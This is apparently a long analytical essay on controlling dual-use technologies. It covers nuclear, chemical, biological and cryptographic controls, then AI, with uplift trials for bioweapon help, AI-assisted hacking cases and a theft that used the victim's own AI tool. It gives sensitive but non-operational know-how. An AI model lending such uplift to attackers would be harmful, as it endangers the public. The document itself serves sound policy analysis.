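Seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975, forming what became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group, which had grown, published common rules for nuclear exports. Buyers had to accept inspections and promise not to use the exports for nuclear explosives, and sellers agreed to be cautious about exporting enrichment and plutonium-separation technology. The group could not easily control the trade in components. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan then bought components from European companies, many of which the control lists did not yet cover. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

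Iraq's secret enrichment program confirmed some of the 1946 panel's doubts about inspection. Iraq was an NPT member with regular inspections, but outsiders uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War because inspectors had mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. The suppliers responded in 1992 with controls on dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it.

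### Nine nuclear states and a strained treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the difference between his numbers and the actual one does not measure what the treaty achieved.

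Iran is now the hardest case for the inspectors. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Reaching that level means removing all but about 12 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, so almost all the work of enriching it to weapons grade is done. With further enrichment, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure.

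Nobody outside Iran is known to have verified what has happened to the stockpile since. In November 2026, two months after its board referred Iran to the Security Council, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Iran has long denied seeking a bomb.

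The treaty's members are also divided about what it requires of them. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the May conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement. The United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian nuclear weapon. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. The five recognized nuclear powers, despite their other disagreements, worked together to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, has expired.

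### Nitrogen for food and explosives

Chemists had faced a similar overlap much earlier, with ammonia. Plants need nitrogen but most cannot take it from the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to "fix" it by combining it with hydrogen under high pressure and heat, with the help of a catalyst:

N<sub>2</sub> + 3H<sub>2</sub> → 2NH<sub>3</sub>

Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF, which opened its first full-scale plant in 1913. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated that fertilizer from the process fed 48% of the people then alive, roughly 3.2 billion. Vaclav Smil's *Enriching the Earth* (2001) had put the share at about 40%. Both figures depend on assumptions about what people would eat and how farmers would adapt without synthetic fertilizer.

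Ammonia is also a starting material for nitric acid, which is used to make TNT and most other military explosives. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, Germany kept making munitions with synthetic ammonia. No government could have banned the process without giving up the fertilizer, and no one could restrict access to air, which supplies the nitrogen. Governments instead regulated finished products, with rules on who may buy explosive fertilizers such as ammonium nitrate.

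Haber also organized the war's first large poison gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915, using chlorine, a common industrial chemical. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers by 1918, far fewer than explosives did, but it caused particular horror. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not making or storing them, and many countries reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first.

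### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, closed that gap, but its drafters had to avoid outlawing much of the chemical industry. They did this with the general purpose criterion, which treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against gas, and law enforcement.

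The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so a waterworks can legally store tons of chlorine, but an army that puts chlorine in a bomb has made a chemical weapon. This criterion suits dual-use goods because it permits legitimate uses and also covers substances unknown to the diplomats who wrote it. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. It counted as a chemical weapon even though it was not on the convention's lists, and members added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

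Inspectors cannot see intentions, so they look at the types and quantities of chemicals a company handles. A dye factory would raise suspicion, for example, if it bought far more of a mustard gas ingredient than its dyes require. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, which determine what companies must declare and how closely inspectors check them. Sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, is on the strictest schedule. Phosgene, which has killed soldiers but is also used to make plastics, is on the loosest. Chlorine is not on any schedule, so it is not routinely monitored, though the ban on its misuse still applies in full.

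The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Nuclear disarmament has achieved nothing comparable. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 metric tons, which excludes any weapons that governments concealed. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, 16 years after its original deadline.

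Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. But international investigators later found its forces responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, which came less than six months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Russia denied responsibility.

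Private groups can also make chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, used sharpened umbrellas to puncture bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had trained chemists, ample money, its own factory and front companies that bought the ingredients. Nine months earlier, it had killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which was not yet in force, now requires each member to make chemical weapons a crime for people on its territory, but criminal penalties may not deter a group already prepared to commit mass murder.

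The subway attack could have been much worse. The cult had made the sarin in a hurry because it feared a police raid, and the sarin was impure. Its members also had no good way to spread it. With more time, they might have solved both problems.

### What the successes rested on

Aum Shinrikyo also wanted a nuclear weapon and looked for uranium on a sheep station it had bought in Western Australia, but it never came close to building one. With the same money and intentions, it succeeded in making chemical weapons, whose ingredients it could order from suppliers. Its failure to build a weapon that required fissile material is good evidence that scarcity matters, at least against private groups.

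Scarcity explains less about governments' restraint. Japan has an enrichment plant and tons of separated plutonium, and it could probably build a bomb fairly quickly. Sweden and Switzerland studied nuclear weapons and gave them up, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end their programs. These countries had the means or could have acquired them, but American protection, American pressure and the fear that neighbors would follow gave them reasons not to build weapons. Inspections helped by reassuring each country that its neighbors weren't building them either. Large, distinctive plants made that reassurance easier, although Iraq hid some of its own.

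Chemical disarmament had neither advantage, since the ingredients are ordinary and a nerve agent plant can resemble a pesticide plant. It still went further than nuclear disarmament because armies had less to lose by giving up chemical weapons. Wind can blow gas back on the people who release it, trained soldiers have masks and suits, and other weapons do most of the same jobs. Syria's record fits this explanation, as its government used gas mainly against civilians and rebels, who had little protection. Public revulsion also helped, but revulsion at nuclear weapons has not persuaded the nine nuclear states to give up theirs, because they believe the weapons deter attack.

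Shared fear had mixed effects. It led American physicists to censor themselves in 1940, when the German army was overrunning France. In 1946 the fear was just as real, but Stalin feared the American monopoly more than an arms race, and the plan for international ownership failed.

Bostrom mostly credits luck, rather than careful policy, for the fact that humanity has not yet invented a technology that destroys its inventors: "We have just been lucky." A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is difficult and expensive to produce, because of physics rather than any treaty. If anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, inspectors could not control the weapon by tracking its materials.

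Bostrom is right that physics made nuclear weapons manageable to control, but governments still had to negotiate the treaty, pay the inspectors and turn down profitable exports. He partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have the bomb. The argument from luck is stronger as an explanation of why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed the 1946 panel, advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis and later published an essay about it titled "Homage to Plain Dumb Luck". Inspections and export controls limit how many countries have nuclear weapons, but they cannot stop a country that already has them from starting a war by mistake.

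## Controlling dangerous knowledge in biology and cryptography

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count drums of phosgene, but they have no comparable way to track a genome sequence or a code-breaking method. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Secrecy also fails when somebody else makes the same discovery, as rival physicists studying fission did in 1939.

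Knowledge alone is rarely enough to make a weapon. In 1993, two years before its subway attack, Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. The cult had used a harmless strain that vets give to animals as a vaccine. Biologists depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. The need for this skill slows attackers, but governments can't ration the skill as they ration uranium, and many people who worry about AI and biology expect AI to supply it.

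### The publication dilemma

Someone who learns of such a danger faces the publication dilemma of how much to disclose. A vague warning may persuade nobody, but one specific enough to persuade may reveal the method to people who want to use it.

Attackers can learn which weapons to consider from even a vague warning. In 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda had used. It contained a 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's second-in-command. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

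Keeping dangerous findings secret also has drawbacks. Vaccine makers cannot prepare for a virus they don't know about, and outside experts cannot check a claim without seeing the evidence. Whether to publish depends largely on how soon other people would find the same thing and whether defenders can use the information faster than attackers. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks of hearing about it, while a new vaccine usually takes years.

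### Asilomar and a treaty without inspectors

Biologists first restricted their own research because they feared accidents. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. Laboratories would match their precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

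Asilomar, which people often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves, took place under unusually good conditions. The field was small, much of it depended on the same funders, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting is weak evidence about controlling misuse.

Governments dealt with weapons separately, through treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar, bans germs and toxins in types or quantities not justified for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted the same kind of test and added inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks. A member of the biological treaty that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

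The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then broke it with a program that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site, and the dispute continued until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

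Inspections might not have exposed the program. The same fermentation tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a government can destroy a stock of germs before inspectors arrive and regrow it after they leave. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection agreement, adding that visits would reveal the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. Still, inspectors would have made it harder to keep tens of thousands of people at work on a banned program for two decades.

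### The bird flu papers

The publication dilemma became a public dispute in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could gain that ability, and health officials wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild and farmed birds.

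In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's flu papers without the methods. Flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board's compromise needed a system for giving the details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, and nobody managed to set one up. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference in Malta months earlier. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed itself and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full.

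Nobody is known to have used either paper in an attack. That is reassuring but not very informative, since so few people have both the skill and the motive. A clearer lesson is that journals review dangerous results late, when the experimenters, their colleagues and often a conference audience already know them. American officials therefore turned to an earlier stage, when the government decides what to fund.

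### American rules for risky pathogen research

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Accidents at federal laboratories, including one that exposed dozens of staff to possibly live anthrax, helped prompt the decision. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and required the riskiest proposals to go through a special review panel, which saw only a handful of projects.

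A broader policy in May 2024 combined the rules for dual-use research of concern with those for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and made researchers and universities responsible for spotting risky work before experiments began. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one.

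The new policy arrived in July 2026, about ten months late. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account, describes a 12-page document that appears to cover every pathogen instead of a fixed list. The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that helps a pathogen spread or evade the immune system and work that revives extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. An independent board will review doubtful projects, which funding agencies used to judge themselves. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

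Even supporters of tighter rules found the wording vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. Other experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warned that it could leave the country less ready for an outbreak.

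The early results partly support the critics. Huxiu reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay halted, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The policy also covers only federally funded research. A privately funded laboratory could run the same experiments unless Congress passes a law, which the administration says it wants.

### Mirror-image bacteria

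The 2026 list includes work toward mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things use only one form of each. They build their proteins from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could barely detect it, because immune defenses recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

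The group included researchers who had been working toward mirror cells. They judged that making one would take at least a decade, and asked scientists not to try and funders not to pay for it unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since some could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Acting early made this restraint easier. No company sold a product based on mirror bacteria, few careers depended on them, and no army had a program to protect. Publishing was also less risky, because a warning about something nobody can build gives an attacker much less to use than the finished bird flu papers did. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is justified yet. The agreement has held for two years, but nobody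 in it could have built mirror bacteria in that time, so it will face a harder test if the missing steps become easy.

### Academics against the code-breakers

In cryptography, the study of codes, the dangerous knowledge also protects people. Banks use strong encryption, but so can criminals and foreign armies. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work. In the United States, this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones.

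In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, known as RSA after their initials. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product seems to be very hard.

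A toy example uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The recipient publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient reverses this with the secret exponent:

31<sup>7</sup> divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4

An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the 7 and read the message. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

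In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing cryptography research might break arms export laws. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for months while it took legal advice. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application for an encryption device, then withdrew it after protests. The government and researchers settled in 1981 on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA for review before publishing them, and the agency objected to few.

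Secrecy lasted longer when fewer people were working on the same problem. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the equivalent of RSA in 1973. The agency kept it secret, but the MIT team rediscovered it within four years. By contrast, IBM's designers found a powerful way of attacking codes in 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Few outsiders studied such attacks in the 1970s, and academics did not publish this one until about 1990.

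### Encryption as a munition

The government had more success controlling products than papers. American law classed strong encryption as a weapon of war, and in the 1990s it generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible values. Software sold within the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle time on about 120 computers to find a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

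Encryption software spread abroad easily despite US export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT's publishing house sold PGP's source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan. Foreign companies also sold encryption, and a 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed exports of most commercial encryption, of any strength, after a single review.

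Officials had feared that spies and police would lose access to the messages they needed, and some of that happened. Criminal gangs bought encrypted phones from a company called EncroChat, and investigators of child abuse complain that encrypted messaging hides evidence from them. But police often found another way in. French and Dutch officers got into EncroChat's phones in 2020 and read messages before they were encrypted, which led to thousands of arrests. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA was still collecting vast amounts of foreign communications. Agencies do not publish what they missed, so a full count is impossible, but no public evidence shows a loss of access nearly as widespread as officials had predicted.

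The export controls cost American companies sales and left foreign customers with weak protection. The weak modes also remained in software long after the law changed, which left Americans exposed too. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using 1990s export-grade keys, which the attacker could then break. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were open to one version of this attack.

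### The cryptography scare of 2026

AI has now made code-breaking the dangerous side of cryptography. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both attacks openly because neither affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes a cryptographer who thought the timing could hardly be better, because engineers were already choosing replacements for older codes and could test the candidates before adopting them. These replacements make up post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard to solve even with a quantum computer.

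Later findings stayed secret. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay with a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

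In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography, and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

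Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites anonymous sources who said that Google had also paused, that Anthropic had held off since October, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

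The official warning did not name an algorithm, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how experts guessed which ones were affected. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, were. A former NSA official urged everyone to calm down. The programmer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove, and inferred that the secret was probably an attack on a common type of elliptic curve. Bitcoin depends on such curves, and its price fell sharply. The agencies could hardly have avoided giving clues, because operators need to know what to replace. Soghoian worries that replacing algorithms in a frightened rush will itself knock important systems offline.

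Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the secrecy but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to repair systems in use. Goldwasser argues against a slowdown because people trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as disclosed in the article. The joint statement cites her argument with approval.

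The case for a pause rests on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a laboratory that has stopped this research has less to steal. He also reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, AI code-breaking has a chokepoint that the mathematics of the 1970s lacked, since few organizations have such models or enough chips to run them at that scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees what.

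A pause helps only if it gives defenders enough time, and the known figures are discouraging. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their own codes in the first half of 2027, and most organizations will probably take longer. A rival could therefore find the same weaknesses before the codes are replaced, while American researchers had stopped looking for others. Even a quick replacement would not protect messages that someone has already recorded in the hope of breaking them later. Withholding the methods for some months is easier to justify, because it denies attackers a recipe without stopping defenders from searching for weaknesses.

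### Four technologies compared

Weak control over a technology matters most when misuse is catastrophic and repair is slow. Encryption spread despite the export controls, but societies absorbed the harm, and engineers can replace a broken code, though this takes work. Control is also weak in biology, where misuse could cause a pandemic and nobody can replace the human immune system.

| Technology | Chokepoint | Visibility | Cost of misuse | Outcome so far |
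|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Strong: plutonium and enriched uranium | Fairly high, though Iraq hid some plants | A city for each bomb | Nine nuclear states; none has used the bomb in war since 1945 |
| Chemical | Weak: large orders of certain ingredients | Moderate; weapons plants can resemble pesticide plants | Up to thousands of deaths in an attack | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some use continues |
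| Biological | Weak: skill, samples and equipment | Low; vaccine plants use the same tanks | From a few deaths to a pandemic | A ban without inspectors, which the Soviet Union broke; few known attacks |
| Cryptographic | None for published methods; perhaps computing power for AI code-breaking | Very low | Hidden crimes from encryption; stolen money and secrets from code-breaking | Most export controls abandoned by 2000; the 2026 restrictions unsettled |

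## How AI fits the idea of dual use, and where it does not

Anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it, much like a published genome. But building a frontier model takes scarce and expensive chips, so in that respect it is closer to a uranium centrifuge. Unlike a genome or a centrifuge, a single model can help people in unrelated fields, such as virology and bank security. Anyone who calls AI dual-use therefore has to make the case field by field, and the evidence is stronger in some fields than in others.

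### What the models can do

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. Models have since advanced a good deal, and by December they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind working codes.

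AI models still perform unevenly. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. According to *Our latest work*, none of them, including the two that top the group's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Biology and chemistry

The best-known demonstration in chemistry predates ChatGPT. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, a scientist at a small American drug company, and three colleagues described an experiment with the company's software, which designs new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they had it look for toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and unfamiliar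 compounds predicted to be even more toxic.

This case fits the definition of dual use almost perfectly, since the same program served both ends and only the goal changed. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody made the new compounds or tested the predictions, and VX was already well known. Aum Shinrikyo knew about sarin but had trouble making it pure and spreading it, and a list of molecules would not have helped with either. The unfamiliar compounds are more worrying than VX, because inspectors and suppliers watch for the ingredients of known weapons and might miss others.

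Most of the later debate concerns biology and large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. These models do very well on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting, even in the experts' own specialties. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking a biological weapon.

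Researchers run uplift trials to measure what people can do with a model's help, which a high score does not show. They let some people use AI, give others only the internet or some other baseline, and compare the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates such trials. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, detected no significant uplift. In 2025 Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for its model Claude Opus 4, which was one reason the company released it under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues caution that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants.

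Their own trial had 57 novices work entirely on computers, with either several AI models or only the internet. Some spent up to 13 hours on a task. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so a novice with AI was roughly three and a half times as likely to be right. The published figure of 4.16 is larger because it compares odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On three of the four tests experts had also taken, novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them, which suggests people will gain more as they learn to use AI well.

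Laboratory work produced a much weaker result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, where they used a harmless virus to try to learn skills resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference amounts to one person and could easily be chance.

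People with AI did get further on most tasks, and they mastered growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

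The two trials used models of about the same age, and safety filters do not explain the weaker result, because Hong and colleagues had them turned off. A more likely explanation is tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

The result also depends on the baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous flu virus. Half used Beam, a model awaiting release, and half used a competing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. That seems fair for the people who scored zero, but it is less clear for the one participant who did far better than the rest,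 because the trial had no comparison group working without AI. That participant's result matters because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

Comparing a model with its competitors helps a company decide whether to release it, because the comparison shows what the release would add to the models people already have. But if every company does this, each release can look harmless while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

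Uplift also depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone attackers gain information but still struggle with the physical work, while organized groups can pool their skills and make better use of what they learn. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more in their case because they have the laboratories to use it.

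AI is clearly dual-use in biology, because the same knowledge helps someone make a vaccine or a weapon. How much it adds to an attacker's chances is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reasonably describes the evidence on biological uplift as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", and the two largest trials tested models that are now well over a year old.

### Attack and defense in computer security

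In computer security, the evidence includes real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. According to a Korean-language legal column, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), Google published a case in September 2026 in which an intruder used AI to plan and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

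*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The yearly count rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025, and had reached 177 for 2026 by 17 November. In 197 of the 289, AI only assisted a human, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. These are counts of published reports, so part of the rise may come from security companies and journalists looking harder for such attacks.

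In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

Defenders need the same skill as attackers, because a software flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The surge followed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to use its model Claude Mythos to find flaws before attackers could. Attackers can also use each disclosure to target users who have not yet installed the repair, so the benefit depends on how quickly users install it.

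### What AI added to the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers linked to North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Commentators connected the theft to AI before anyone had explained it. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted the expert's warning on 30 October. Three days later, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) predicted that AI would soon make such attacks much worse.

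*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes Binance's own account, published on 3 November. In June an employee looking for an AI coding tool installed infected software by mistake. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's digital wallets. They approached another engineer with a fake job offer and in September sent him a test assignment containing malicious code. In October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

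Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks only that last step was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that this theft was different because the AI belonged to the victim rather than the attackers. The other steps relied on a fake recruiter, reused passwords and similar tricks, and "None of it required a model", Segal says. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he stands to gain from concern about fake interviews, but his list of steps fits Binance's account. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on AI. He told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry now suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers, Ingham (2026) reports in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*.

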